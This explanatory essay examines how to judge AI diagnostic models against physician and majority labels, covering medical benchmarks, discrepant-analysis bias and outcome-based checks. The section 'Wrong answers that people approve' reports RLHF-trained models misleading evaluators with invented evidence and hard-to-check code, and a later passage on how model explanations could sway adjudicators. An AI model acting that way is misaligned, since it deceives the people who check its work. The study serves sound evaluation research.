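Diagnosis is also only part of care. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objects to a press release that said the model outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions", because the task was to write a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients. Brodeur and colleagues accept much of this. They say that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about how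 urgent the case is and where the patient should go next, and they call for trials with real patients. According to Libnanews, Microsoft has announced a study with the same Boston hospital in which patients will use MAI-DxO directly.

### How the physicians' own vote would have scored the model

Physicians who each perform worse than a model can still produce good labels together, as the studies of pooled diagnoses showed. Testing whether majority labels would have failed here would require counting how many of the model's correct answers the physicians' vote marked wrong. Brodeur and colleagues don't report this count, and they had only two physicians per emergency patient, too few for a majority vote. Nori and colleagues had 764 diagnoses for 56 cases, or about 14 per case, which would be enough, but they report the accuracy of individual physicians, not of their vote.

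The average still sets a limit on what the vote could have achieved. For the correct diagnosis to win an outright majority, more than half of the physicians must name it. If that happens on a share *m* of the cases, the average accuracy must be greater than *m*/2, even if nobody is right on any other case. The physicians' average was 0.199, so

*m* < 2 × 0.199 = 0.398.

Most physicians therefore gave the correct diagnosis on fewer than 40% of the cases, assuming that about the same number of physicians attempted each one. MAI-DxO was right on about 80%, so on at least 40% of the cases it gave the correct diagnosis and most of the physicians did not. This holds whether the physicians' errors were random or shared.

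A vote might still have marked some of those answers correct, because the correct diagnosis only has to be the most common one. If three of 14 physicians name it and no other disease gets more than two votes, it wins. The averages don't show whether the wrong answers were scattered or concentrated on one familiar disease.

The limit is also higher for physicians who did better. Physicians with reference materials averaged 36.1% accuracy, so the correct diagnosis could have had a majority on up to 72% of the journal cases, 11 points below MAI-DxO's score. On the emergency cases, physicians averaged 46.8%. The limit at that accuracy is 94%, so their majority could have beaten the system. These physicians also had to work out which tests to order, while a panel that labels data would usually get the complete file.

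The earlier version of the Boston paper contains a more direct comparison, although it concerns probabilities and not diagnoses. An earlier study had asked 553 practitioners to estimate how likely a disease was before and after a test. They were mostly physicians, more than half of them still in training. An expert panel had derived the correct ranges from published research, and the researchers put the same questions to o1-preview. These are four of the twelve results, with the median answer for the model and the practitioners:

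| Question | Published range | o1-preview | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, after a positive stress test | 2–11% | 10.9% | 70% |
| Breast cancer, after a positive test | 3–9% | 2.8% | 50% |
| Pneumonia, before any test | 25–42% | 70% | 80% |
| Urinary tract infection, after a positive test | 0–8.3% | 90% | 80% |

If the practitioners had voted on whether each disease was more likely than not, most would have voted yes on the heart question, because more than half put the probability at 70% or higher. The published range is below 50%, so the correct answer is no, and o1-preview's estimate was also below 50%. A majority vote would have labeled the model's correct answer wrong, and adding more voters to the 553 would hardly have helped.

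On the pneumonia and urinary infection questions, the practitioners would also have voted yes when the published answer is no, but here o1-preview made the same mistake, so the majority label would have marked its wrong answers correct. The vote would have been right on six of the other nine questions and too close to call on three, including breast cancer. Practitioners who estimate probabilities quickly may do worse than a panel that studies a file. But the experts who set the published ranges came from the same profession and avoided these mistakes by looking up the research instead of voting on their impressions.

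## Whether experts recognise a better answer when they are shown it

If physicians can usually recognise a correct diagnosis that they didn't think of, researchers could correct many wrong majority labels by showing the panel the model's answer and holding a second vote. The second vote helps only if the physicians also reject the model's wrong answers, because a panel that accepted every suggestion would just reproduce the model's answers.

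### What physicians ask for and what they write

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, lets researchers compare what physicians look for in an answer with what they write themselves. In each of its 5,000 health conversations, a model has to answer the user's last message. As HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, listing criteria such as facts to include or jargon to avoid.

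Each criterion carries points, which are negative for harmful advice. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began, and −8 for recommending an unsafe painkiller. An answer that advises calling an ambulance but also recommends the painkiller gets 2 of the 15 available points, a score of 0.13.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, decides which criteria an answer meets. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.32. Physicians who wrote answers without AI help scored lower than the latest models, although OpenAI points out that doctors don't normally write chat messages of this kind.

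OpenAI also showed physicians some of the models' answers and asked them to write better ones. The physicians improved on answers from the September 2024 models. They no longer did so with the April 2025 models, as BiopharmaTrend's *OpenAI introduces open benchmark to assess AI performance in realistic healthcare scenarios* also reports.

The newer answers probably still had room for improvement, since o3 missed about 40% of the points across the whole benchmark. The physicians who wrote the rubrics had thought of things those answers lacked, but the physicians who edited the answers apparently didn't add enough of them to raise the score. This suggests an expert can read a good answer without noticing what another expert would find missing.

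In April 2026 OpenAI released a harder test for questions that clinicians ask at work, described in *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026). At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric. The study also gave physicians a much better chance than most studies do, because a specialist in the relevant field answered each of the 525 tasks with unlimited time and web access, but no AI.

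These are the scores out of 100, most of them from OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the paper. ChatGPT for Clinicians is a version of the chatbot with added tools for medical work, which ran on GPT-5.4:

| Task | ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 alone | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a patient's care | 51.0 | about 51 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
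| Medical research | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |
| All tasks | 59.0 | 48.1 | 43.7 |

The specialists earned fewer than half of the points that other physicians thought a good answer deserved. The scores fit two explanations. Physicians may be able to describe a better answer than they would write, which would support the idea that judging is easier than producing. Or they may disagree about what a good answer contains, so that a specialist can write a sound one and still miss a colleague's criteria.

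Much of the overall gap also has little to do with medical judgment. In writing and documentation, GPT-5.4 alone barely beat the physicians, and only the clinical version had a large lead. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* notes that nobody knows how much of the gain comes from that version's setup and how much from OpenAI's benchmark design. The lead in advice on patient care, the task closest to a panel's work, was about eight points.

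Answer length probably isn't the main reason for the models' lead. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, but the scoring deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000.

The tasks aren't typical of clinical work. Soskin Hicks and colleagues chose them from 15,079 candidates, increasing the share of examples that were difficult for OpenAI's recent models by a factor of about 3.5. In about a third of the tasks, physicians were deliberately trying to make the model fail. This selection lowers the models' scores, especially OpenAI's, but doesn't specifically target tasks that physicians find hard. The clinical version outscored the physicians by 69.0 to 55.7 on typical questions from ordinary use, and did about as well as they did on the difficult ones.

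### When one company makes the test, the grader and the model

OpenAI wrote HealthBench, supplied the model that grades it, and sells several of the models with the highest scores. A peer reviewer for *Nature Medicine* called this "epistemic circularity" when assessing *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, which used HealthBench with GPT-4.1 as the only grader and found GPT-5 among the best systems. A company that trains its models towards a certain style may also favour that style when it writes criteria, and its grading model may score that style higher. This would give the company's models an advantage even if they had never seen the test questions, especially on matters of taste such as how to express uncertainty.

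Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues accepted the point and ran a second test. They took 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked a GPT model during routine care. Twelve physicians rated six AI systems' answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The three general models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, while two specialised clinical tools and Google's search summaries averaged between 3.17 and 3.27. All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

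That result makes it unlikely that the difference between the two groups was an artefact of OpenAI's grader. The reviewer still saw some circularity in the revised HealthBench scores, which now came from three AI graders, and thought the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence. But the physicians only compared AI systems with one another, and nobody checked their ratings against patient outcomes. Some of the gap may also reflect presentation, since clarity was one of the four qualities the physicians rated and OpenEvidence, one of the clinical tools, scored poorly on it.

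OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than those of other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The panel reviewed 3,500 answers. OpenAI doesn't say whether the panel knew who had written each one.

These ratings involve no automated grader, but the physicians may prefer the model's answers only because the model has learned what physicians like to read. Other physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers for OpenAI, which turns their feedback into rubrics that it uses to improve its models.

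### Wrong answers that people approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval can make wrong answers more convincing. In the usual version of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model then trains to get high predicted ratings.

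One of their tasks was to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, or a few thousand words. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. The other task was to write short programs, which people had ten minutes to check. The researchers knew the correct answers and asked how often people accepted a wrong one, before and after the training:

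| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with ratings of answers to this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training raised overall approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the model was right. After the training, evaluators on the reading task accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than chance.

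The trained models made more consistent arguments and invented more believable evidence. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer and cited the model's made-up statistics as the reason. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often. The flaw in the reward, rather than training itself, therefore seems to have made the wrong outputs more misleading.

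These percentages are a poor guide to how a panel of physicians would do, because the evaluators were mostly teachers, writers and students, the models were small, and three minutes isn't enough to read the passage properly. The correct answers on the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful people working together could evidently handle questions that were too hard for individuals in a hurry.

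The finding still matters for medicine because a physician can't test a diagnosis by running it, as a programmer can with a program, and an unusual diagnosis may be hard to check even with plenty of time. A high approval rate from physicians is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often they miss errors. Before OpenAI launched its clinical chatbot, doctors tested it in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to The Decoder. If they noticed only one error in five, as the single reviewers did in Cecil and Freedman's study of chatbot answers, about 2% of the responses would have contained an error rather than 0.4%.

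### Physicians asked to settle real disagreements

An urgent care service in California gave physicians more time and more information to decide who was right. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 video visits at a clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, and K Health, the company that makes the AI system. Before each visit, the system questioned the patient and recommended a diagnosis, drugs, tests and referrals. The physician could scroll down to see these recommendations, but nobody recorded whether they did.

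The AI and the physician agreed on everything in 262 visits and differed on something in 199. Four experienced physicians served as adjudicators, and at least two of them reviewed each disputed visit, spending about 20 minutes on the patient's answers, the transcript and both sets of recommendations. They also reviewed a random 85 of the 262 visits with no disagreement, and the researchers weighted the results to represent all 461.

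The adjudicators rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' in 67.1%. They preferred the AI in 20.8% of visits and the physician in 11.3%. If nearly all of those preferences came from the 199 disputed visits, they preferred the AI in about 48% of those visits and the physician in about 26%.

The most common reason for preferring the AI was that the physician had skipped a useful test or treated the patient without one. For example, the physician might prescribe a drug for repeated urinary infections without ordering a urine culture. Physicians did better when the patient's story changed during the visit or they could see something on the video.

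These are good examples of answers that experts can recognise without having produced them. A busy physician forgets the culture, and a colleague with 20 minutes to review the case sees that it is missing. But the colleague can check the omission against a published guideline. The adjudicators' definition of "optimal" also required following guidelines, and the AI system contained rules taken from them. The study therefore shows that physicians can recognise when an answer follows accepted practice more closely than a colleague's answer did, but not that they would recognise an answer that was right for reasons accepted practice doesn't cover.

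There are other reasons for caution. The adjudicators knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the adjudication. In 114 of the 199 disputed visits, the first two adjudicators' scores differed enough to require a third adjudicator. The sample also favoured the AI, because it covered only kinds of symptoms on which the system had previously been accurate and excluded 133 visits in which the system's confidence was too low for full recommendations.

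### Mistakes in answer keys for mathematics and programming

Outside medicine, experts can sometimes prove that an answer key is wrong by working through the problem. Experts wrote or approved these keys, though not by majority vote, so the errors show how much experts can miss when they approve an answer.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a model gets a point if its answer matches theirs. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI then had people review the set, and it released a corrected version in June, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, addressing errors in 42% of the set.

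The final figure is higher than the number of early flags, so the human reviewers did more than discard false alarms, though some of the later corrections may have concerned smaller errors. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised models' scores but left their order much the same. Both results are what one would expect when models don't share the mistakes in the answer key, which had made them look less capable than they were. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

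SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports. A model writes a fix, and the fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. Three software engineers approved each task in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks.

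The most common flaw was a test that required one particular fix for the bug. In one task, the tests loaded a function named `get_annotation`, which was not named in the task description. A correct fix that gave the function another name failed immediately. Three engineers had let the task through, although the flaw is easy to see once someone points it out.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks a strong model often failed, where such flaws should be most common. Those 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the full set, but the true share could be higher because the engineers didn't examine the other 362 tasks.

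OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for 731 tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of those to be broken. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, about a third of the benchmark.

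The engineers formed an opinion of each task before they read the AI's analysis, a sensible precaution against the kind of persuasion that Wen and colleagues found. But they saw only the tasks that the filter had flagged. One person who checked the whole set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, according to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. That estimate leaves out tasks whose tests are too lenient, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's.

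### Why checking only the disagreements inflates the score

Re-examining only the discordant cases saves experts' expensive time and targets the cases where somebody must be wrong, but it can bias the results. Laboratories have long used this method, called discrepant analysis, to evaluate new tests for infections. A new test may detect infections that the old one misses, so researchers run a further test on those specimens and correct the labels, as *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* explains. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) calculated that the method usually makes a new test look better than it is.

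The reason is that nobody looks at the cases on which the old label and the new test are wrong together. Suppose a panel labels 1,000 cases with two possible answers and is right on 800. Model A is right on 90% of cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. Model B is right on 88% but repeats half of the panel's mistakes. Experts then re-examine every case on which a model disagreed with the panel, and they always find the correct answer:

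| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and panel both right | 720 | 780 |
| Only the model right | 180 | 100 |
| Only the panel right | 80 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 100 |
| Score against the original labels | 74% | 88% |
| Score after the re-examination | 92% | 98% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 88% |

The re-examination gives Model A credit for the 180 correct answers that the panel had marked wrong, but 20 of its wrong answers are still marked correct, so its final score is two points too high. Model B shares 100 mistakes with the panel, so its final score is ten points too high. As a result, Model B still ranks first even with perfect adjudicators, although it is the worse model.

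The method preserves the model's true lead over the panel because it raises both scores by the same amount. In the comparison with Model A, the panel's score rises to 82%, and the model's lead is still the true ten points. Researchers who only want to know whether a model beats its panel can therefore ignore the cases on which the two agree, provided that the adjudicators are reliable.

Even that comparison fails if the model's explanations persuade the adjudicators. Suppose they accept all of Model A's correct answers and about 70% of its wrong ones, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers in one of Wen and colleagues' experiments. Model A then wins 56 of the 80 disagreements it should have lost. Its score rises to 97.6%, and its lead over the panel more than doubles, to 21 points.

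Researchers can reduce the bias by using several models to find doubtful labels. If experts re-examine every case on which either model differed from the panel, Model A's correct answers expose most of the mistakes that Model B shares with the panel. Only about ten wrong labels remain, and on the corrected labels Model A scores 91% and Model B 89%, which ranks them correctly. This works less well when the models have similar training and make the same mistakes.

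Some evidence suggests that a model and its reference are wrong together often enough to matter. In the urgent care study, the adjudicators rated both the AI's and the physician's recommendations as inadequate or potentially harmful in about 5% of visits, compared with about 3% expected if their failures were unrelated. On SWE-bench Pro, the best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those may be wrong programs that passed only because the tests were weak, a flaw the engineers often reported.

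The more direct remedy is to re-examine a random sample of the cases where the model and panel agree, as Zeltzer and colleagues did. Model B and the panel agree on 880 cases. A tenth of these, 88 cases, would contain about ten shared mistakes, and multiplying by ten gives the correct total of 100. The estimate is rough, since another sample of 88 could easily contain six or fourteen.

Sampling can reveal a mistake shared by the AI and the treating physician only if the adjudicators don't make it too. In the urgent care study, the adjudicators were physicians who read the same kind of information as the treating doctors and had no record of how the patients fared afterwards. If a mistake is common among physicians, the AI, the treating physician and the adjudicator could all have made it.

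## Checking labels against later outcomes

*When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, 2008) considers how to judge a diagnostic test that may be better than the reference standard when there is no perfect test to compare them with. It advises researchers to use a "fair umpire" to settle the cases on which the two tests disagree. A fair umpire can make mistakes, but it must be able to tell people with the disease from people without it, and it must not favour either test. It may be another test, exposure to a known cause of the disease, or a later outcome, such as the course of the illness or the response to treatment.

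Researchers can treat a model as the new test and the majority label as the old one. They record both answers for each patient, wait, and then check which answer better fits the outcome in the cases where the two disagreed. In the example of the five physicians, the biopsy provided this check for one patient.

Whether the umpire is equally accurate for both sides can matter more than its overall accuracy. Take 100 disagreements in which the model is right 69 times and the panel 31 times, as in the earlier example of a 90% model and an 80% panel. Suppose the umpire is right 80% of the time, whichever side is right. It will support the model in 0.8 × 69 + 0.2 × 31, or about 61 cases, which understates the model's lead but still shows it. Now suppose the umpire is always right when the panel is, but only 71% of the time when the model is. It is still right in 80 of the 100 cases, but it supports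 the model in only 49, so the model no longer appears to lead.

It can be hard to find an independent way to settle disagreements between two methods. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* covers ten studies of a test that looks for many gut infections at once. In four of them, researchers re-tested specimens on which the new test and the standard laboratory methods disagreed, but the confirmatory tests were not independent enough of the methods being compared. Asking more physicians to settle disagreements between a model and a physician panel has the same weakness.

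### Patients whose heart scan was normal

A model's "false positive" may be a real diagnosis that the old standard missed, as *Tarnished gold* (BMJ, 2012) points out. *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (Attia, Kapa, Lopez-Jimenez and colleagues, 2019) followed such patients over time. Its model was trained to detect a weak heart from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The labels came from ultrasound measurements of the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that each beat pumps out. An ejection fraction of 35% or less counted as dysfunction.

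On 52,870 new patients, the model detected 86.3% of those with dysfunction and cleared 85.7% of those without. Ordinary scoring counts the remaining 14.3% as false alarms. But among patients without dysfunction, those the model had flagged went on to develop it at 4.1 times the rate of those it had cleared (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). If the false alarms had been random, the two rates would have been about the same, so the flags contained information about the patients' hearts that the labels did not.

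The ultrasound may still have been right on the day, because a heart can pump normally while a disease that will weaken it is already changing its electrical signal. Most flagged patients may also have stayed well despite the fourfold rate, since four times a small risk can still be small. When the model was later tested in Europe, it had only "moderate success" at predicting future dysfunction, according to the review *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation*.

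Some of the disagreements were only about the cutoff. Another review, *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, reports that 59% of the model's false positives had an ejection fraction between 35% and 49%, a mild to moderate weakness that counted as healthy under that cutoff.

Running a model on old recordings can shorten the wait for outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Electrocardiogram Screening for Asymptomatic Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* tested a different ECG model in the general population and found 32 people with dysfunction. Sixteen of them had an older ECG on file, typically from almost six years before, and the model scored 12 of those 16 recordings above its threshold. These results suggest that some people could have been diagnosed earlier, but the sample is small, and the comparison would also need old recordings from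 people who stayed healthy.

### Cancer grades and deaths

Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*, compared a model's grades with pathologists' grades by checking both against which patients later died of prostate cancer. Pathologists grade the cancer from 1 to 5 by the tumour's growth pattern under the microscope, and two pathologists often disagree. The model had learned to recognise these patterns from images that pathologists had annotated. Wulczyn and colleagues ran it on stored tissue from a hospital in Graz, Austria, and identified deaths from the disease using death certificates.

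The C-index measures how well a method ranks patients by risk. It uses pairs of patients in which one is known to have died of prostate cancer sooner than the other, and gives the proportion of pairs in which the method assigned the higher risk to the one who died sooner, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. In 1,517 cases with a pathologist's grade, the model scored 0.87 and the pathologists 0.79, a difference of 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.15).

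The cases where the model and the pathologists disagreed are more informative. Pathologists had given 436 men one of the three most dangerous grades, and the model put 181 of those men in its two lowest risk groups. None of the 181 died of prostate cancer, although 3.5% of all the patients did. With a group this small, the true risk could still be as high as about 1.6%. Wulczyn and colleagues had made the model's five groups the same size as the pathologists', so the model must also have put 181 men from the pathologists' two lowest grades into its three highest risk groups. Survival tended to be worse when the model gave a higher risk than the pathologist.

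Deaths are a fair test of the grades only if treatment didn't bias the comparison. A high grade makes further treatment more likely, and if that treatment saved men's lives, the pathologists' high grades would look like false alarms. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 1,327 men with no recorded treatment after surgery, and the model again outperformed the pathologists, 0.85 to 0.77. Some of those men may have been treated elsewhere.

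The model had one advantage over the pathologists, because Wulczyn and colleagues used the recorded deaths to decide how much each growth pattern should add to the risk score. They always left out the case they were scoring, and they report similar results when they converted the patterns directly into grades.

This is good evidence that a model trained on experts' labels can outperform routine expert grading. Each expert grade came from the original hospital report, so the study didn't compare the model with a majority label. Wulczyn and colleagues say the model still needs to be compared with specialists or consensus panels.

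### Cancers that appear between screenings

When radiologists read a mammogram as healthy, nobody takes a biopsy to check. Some of their mistakes come to light later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The MASAI trial in Sweden used these cancers to compare two ways of screening 105,934 women (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026)). The trial randomly assigned each woman to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find cancers.

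The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the other group 1.76. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) described this as a 12% reduction. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial didn't establish a reduction. It did meet its stated aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. These figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The difference matches the 29% increase in detection that ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports from an earlier analysis.

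AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. The women were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups should have contained about the same number of cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis. Both kinds raise the detection rate, because it counts every cancer found at screening as a success.

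Following both groups for longer would help separate the two explanations. If AI mostly brings diagnoses forward, the other group should catch up at later screenings. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers and fewer large ones, which would be surprising if the extra detections were all harmless, though these comparisons were only descriptive.

MASAI tested a screening workflow rather than individual labels. Radiologists read mammograms in both groups, so the result can't show whether the AI or the radiologist was right when they disagreed about a mammogram.

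### When reviewers and patients give different answers

Three studies of AI advice in African clinics let us compare experts' ratings with patients' outcomes. Two tested AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, see most patients there. As an officer types notes, the tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check them and shows a green, yellow or red signal.

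*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to officers who had the tool with visits to officers who didn't, 39,849 visits in all. Physicians who didn't know which officers had it rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Penda also phoned patients about eight days after the visit. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

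Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then enrolled 9,691 patients in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). The trial's main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged from events after the visit.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a plan for each patient and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician then examined and treated the same patient independently, so the model's advice never affected the treatment. Research staff also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not the physician had ordered them.

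| Study | Experts who read the notes | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, Kenya | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool | 3.8% did not feel better with the tool, 4.3% without it (not significant) |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high with the tool | Treatment failed for 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without it (not significant) |
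| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | Preferred the plans revised after AI advice | No significant increase in detection of the three conditions |

In the Kenyan trial, the tool looks slightly harmful in the raw figures and slightly helpful after adjustment for the clinic and the officer. The adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably changed the result because the two groups' patients were unevenly distributed across the clinics.

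These results don't prove that the experts who read the notes were wrong. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the officer does, so a real improvement in care may barely change their outcomes. Korom and colleagues' figures imply about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits. If one in ten of the avoided errors would have left a patient still feeling ill a week later, the share of patients who felt ill then would fall by about 0.55 percentage points, close to the 0.5 they observed.

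Good advice also helps only if officers act on it. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those visits and ignored it in 23.2%.

The Nigerian study gives a stronger reason to doubt the experts' ratings. Academic physicians who had only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Someone who reads only a note can't tell what the health worker failed to ask or write down, and may reward a plan for being well written. Most diagnostic panels have the same limitation, because they label written summaries. But the laboratory tests covered only three conditions, so they can't show whether the advice helped with others.

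### How many patients an outcome check needs

The difference that Korom and colleagues found in their telephone calls, from 4.3% to 3.8%, would matter to a clinic that sees 1,000 patients a day. To detect a real difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients. The number 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no difference, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting one that exists. With *p*₁ = 0.043 and *p*₂ = 0.038, the answer is about 24,000 patients in each group.

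Korom and colleagues had outcomes for fewer than 8,000 patients in each group, because only about 38.5% of patients answered the call. A study of that size had about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. At the same response rate, they would have needed about 63,000 visits per group, or somewhat more after allowing for the fact that patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. For rarer events such as hospital admission and death, Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients.

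An improvement is much easier to detect if researchers study only the patients for whom the model and the officer recommend different treatments. Suppose the two would give the same treatment to 80% of patients. The whole improvement must then come from the other 20%, so an overall fall of 0.5 percentage points requires a fall of 2.5 points among them, from 4.3% to 1.8%. Detecting that takes about 740 patients per group, or 1,480 in all, and researchers would need to screen about 7,400 to find them. For a fair comparison, they would have to randomly assign each of the 1,480 patients to the model's plan or the officer's.

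### How outcomes can mislead

Researchers learn the outcome only for patients who get tested or can be traced. Suppose the model diagnoses the rarer disease and the panel diagnoses the familiar one in 100 patients, and the model is right about 40 of them. Doctors biopsy only the patients who fail to improve, who include 30 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60. The biopsies would support the model in 30 of 42 cases, or 71%, although it was right in only 40% of all 100.

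The bias can also run the other way. If doctors rarely test people whom the panel has called healthy, many of the model's correct warnings will never be confirmed. The Nigerian team reduced both problems by offering tests based on symptoms. The Austrian researchers had death certificates, which don't depend on whether a patient returns to the hospital.

Treatment can prevent the event that a model predicted. If 40 of 100 flagged patients would have had a heart attack, and treatment prevents three-quarters of those attacks, only ten occur. More effective treatment therefore makes the warnings look less accurate. Penda partly avoided this problem by running AI Consult for officers without access and storing the alerts without showing them. Hidden alerts can't change the treatment, though the clinician's own diagnosis still does.

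A good decision can also end badly. On files where seven in ten patients have the familiar disease, the sensible diagnosis is wrong 30% of the time. Researchers can allow for this by recording probabilities and averaging the squared gap between each probability and the result, which is 1 if the patient has the rarer disease and 0 if not. A lower average is better. A model that gives the rarer disease a 30% chance will average 0.21 on such files, while a majority label that names the familiar disease gives the rarer one a 0% chance and averages 0.30. The model scores better because its probability reflects the uncertainty, even if it names the same disease as the panel.

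Results may arrive after developers have replaced the model. Michigan Public (2026) reported on the Kenyan trial in July 2026, a year after the trial enrolled its last patients. By then, OpenAI had released several models more capable than GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" for that reason. The Austrian study followed its full group of patients for a median of 13 years, which would be too long to wait when evaluating a model in use today.

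But once researchers know which men died, they can test any later model on the same stored slides without waiting again, as Wulczyn and colleagues did with tissue up to 25 years old. This doesn't work for a model whose advice changes what clinicians do, because the old records contain only what happened without that advice. Published records may also have been in a model's training data.

### Putting late results back into the labels

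Outcome checks work best when the event is fairly common, happens soon and is easy to recognise, and when researchers can observe it for everyone, whatever the panel decided. Cancer registries and death records come close to meeting these conditions for some diseases. If a sore throat would have cleared up anyway, the patient's recovery is very little evidence of whether the diagnosis was right.

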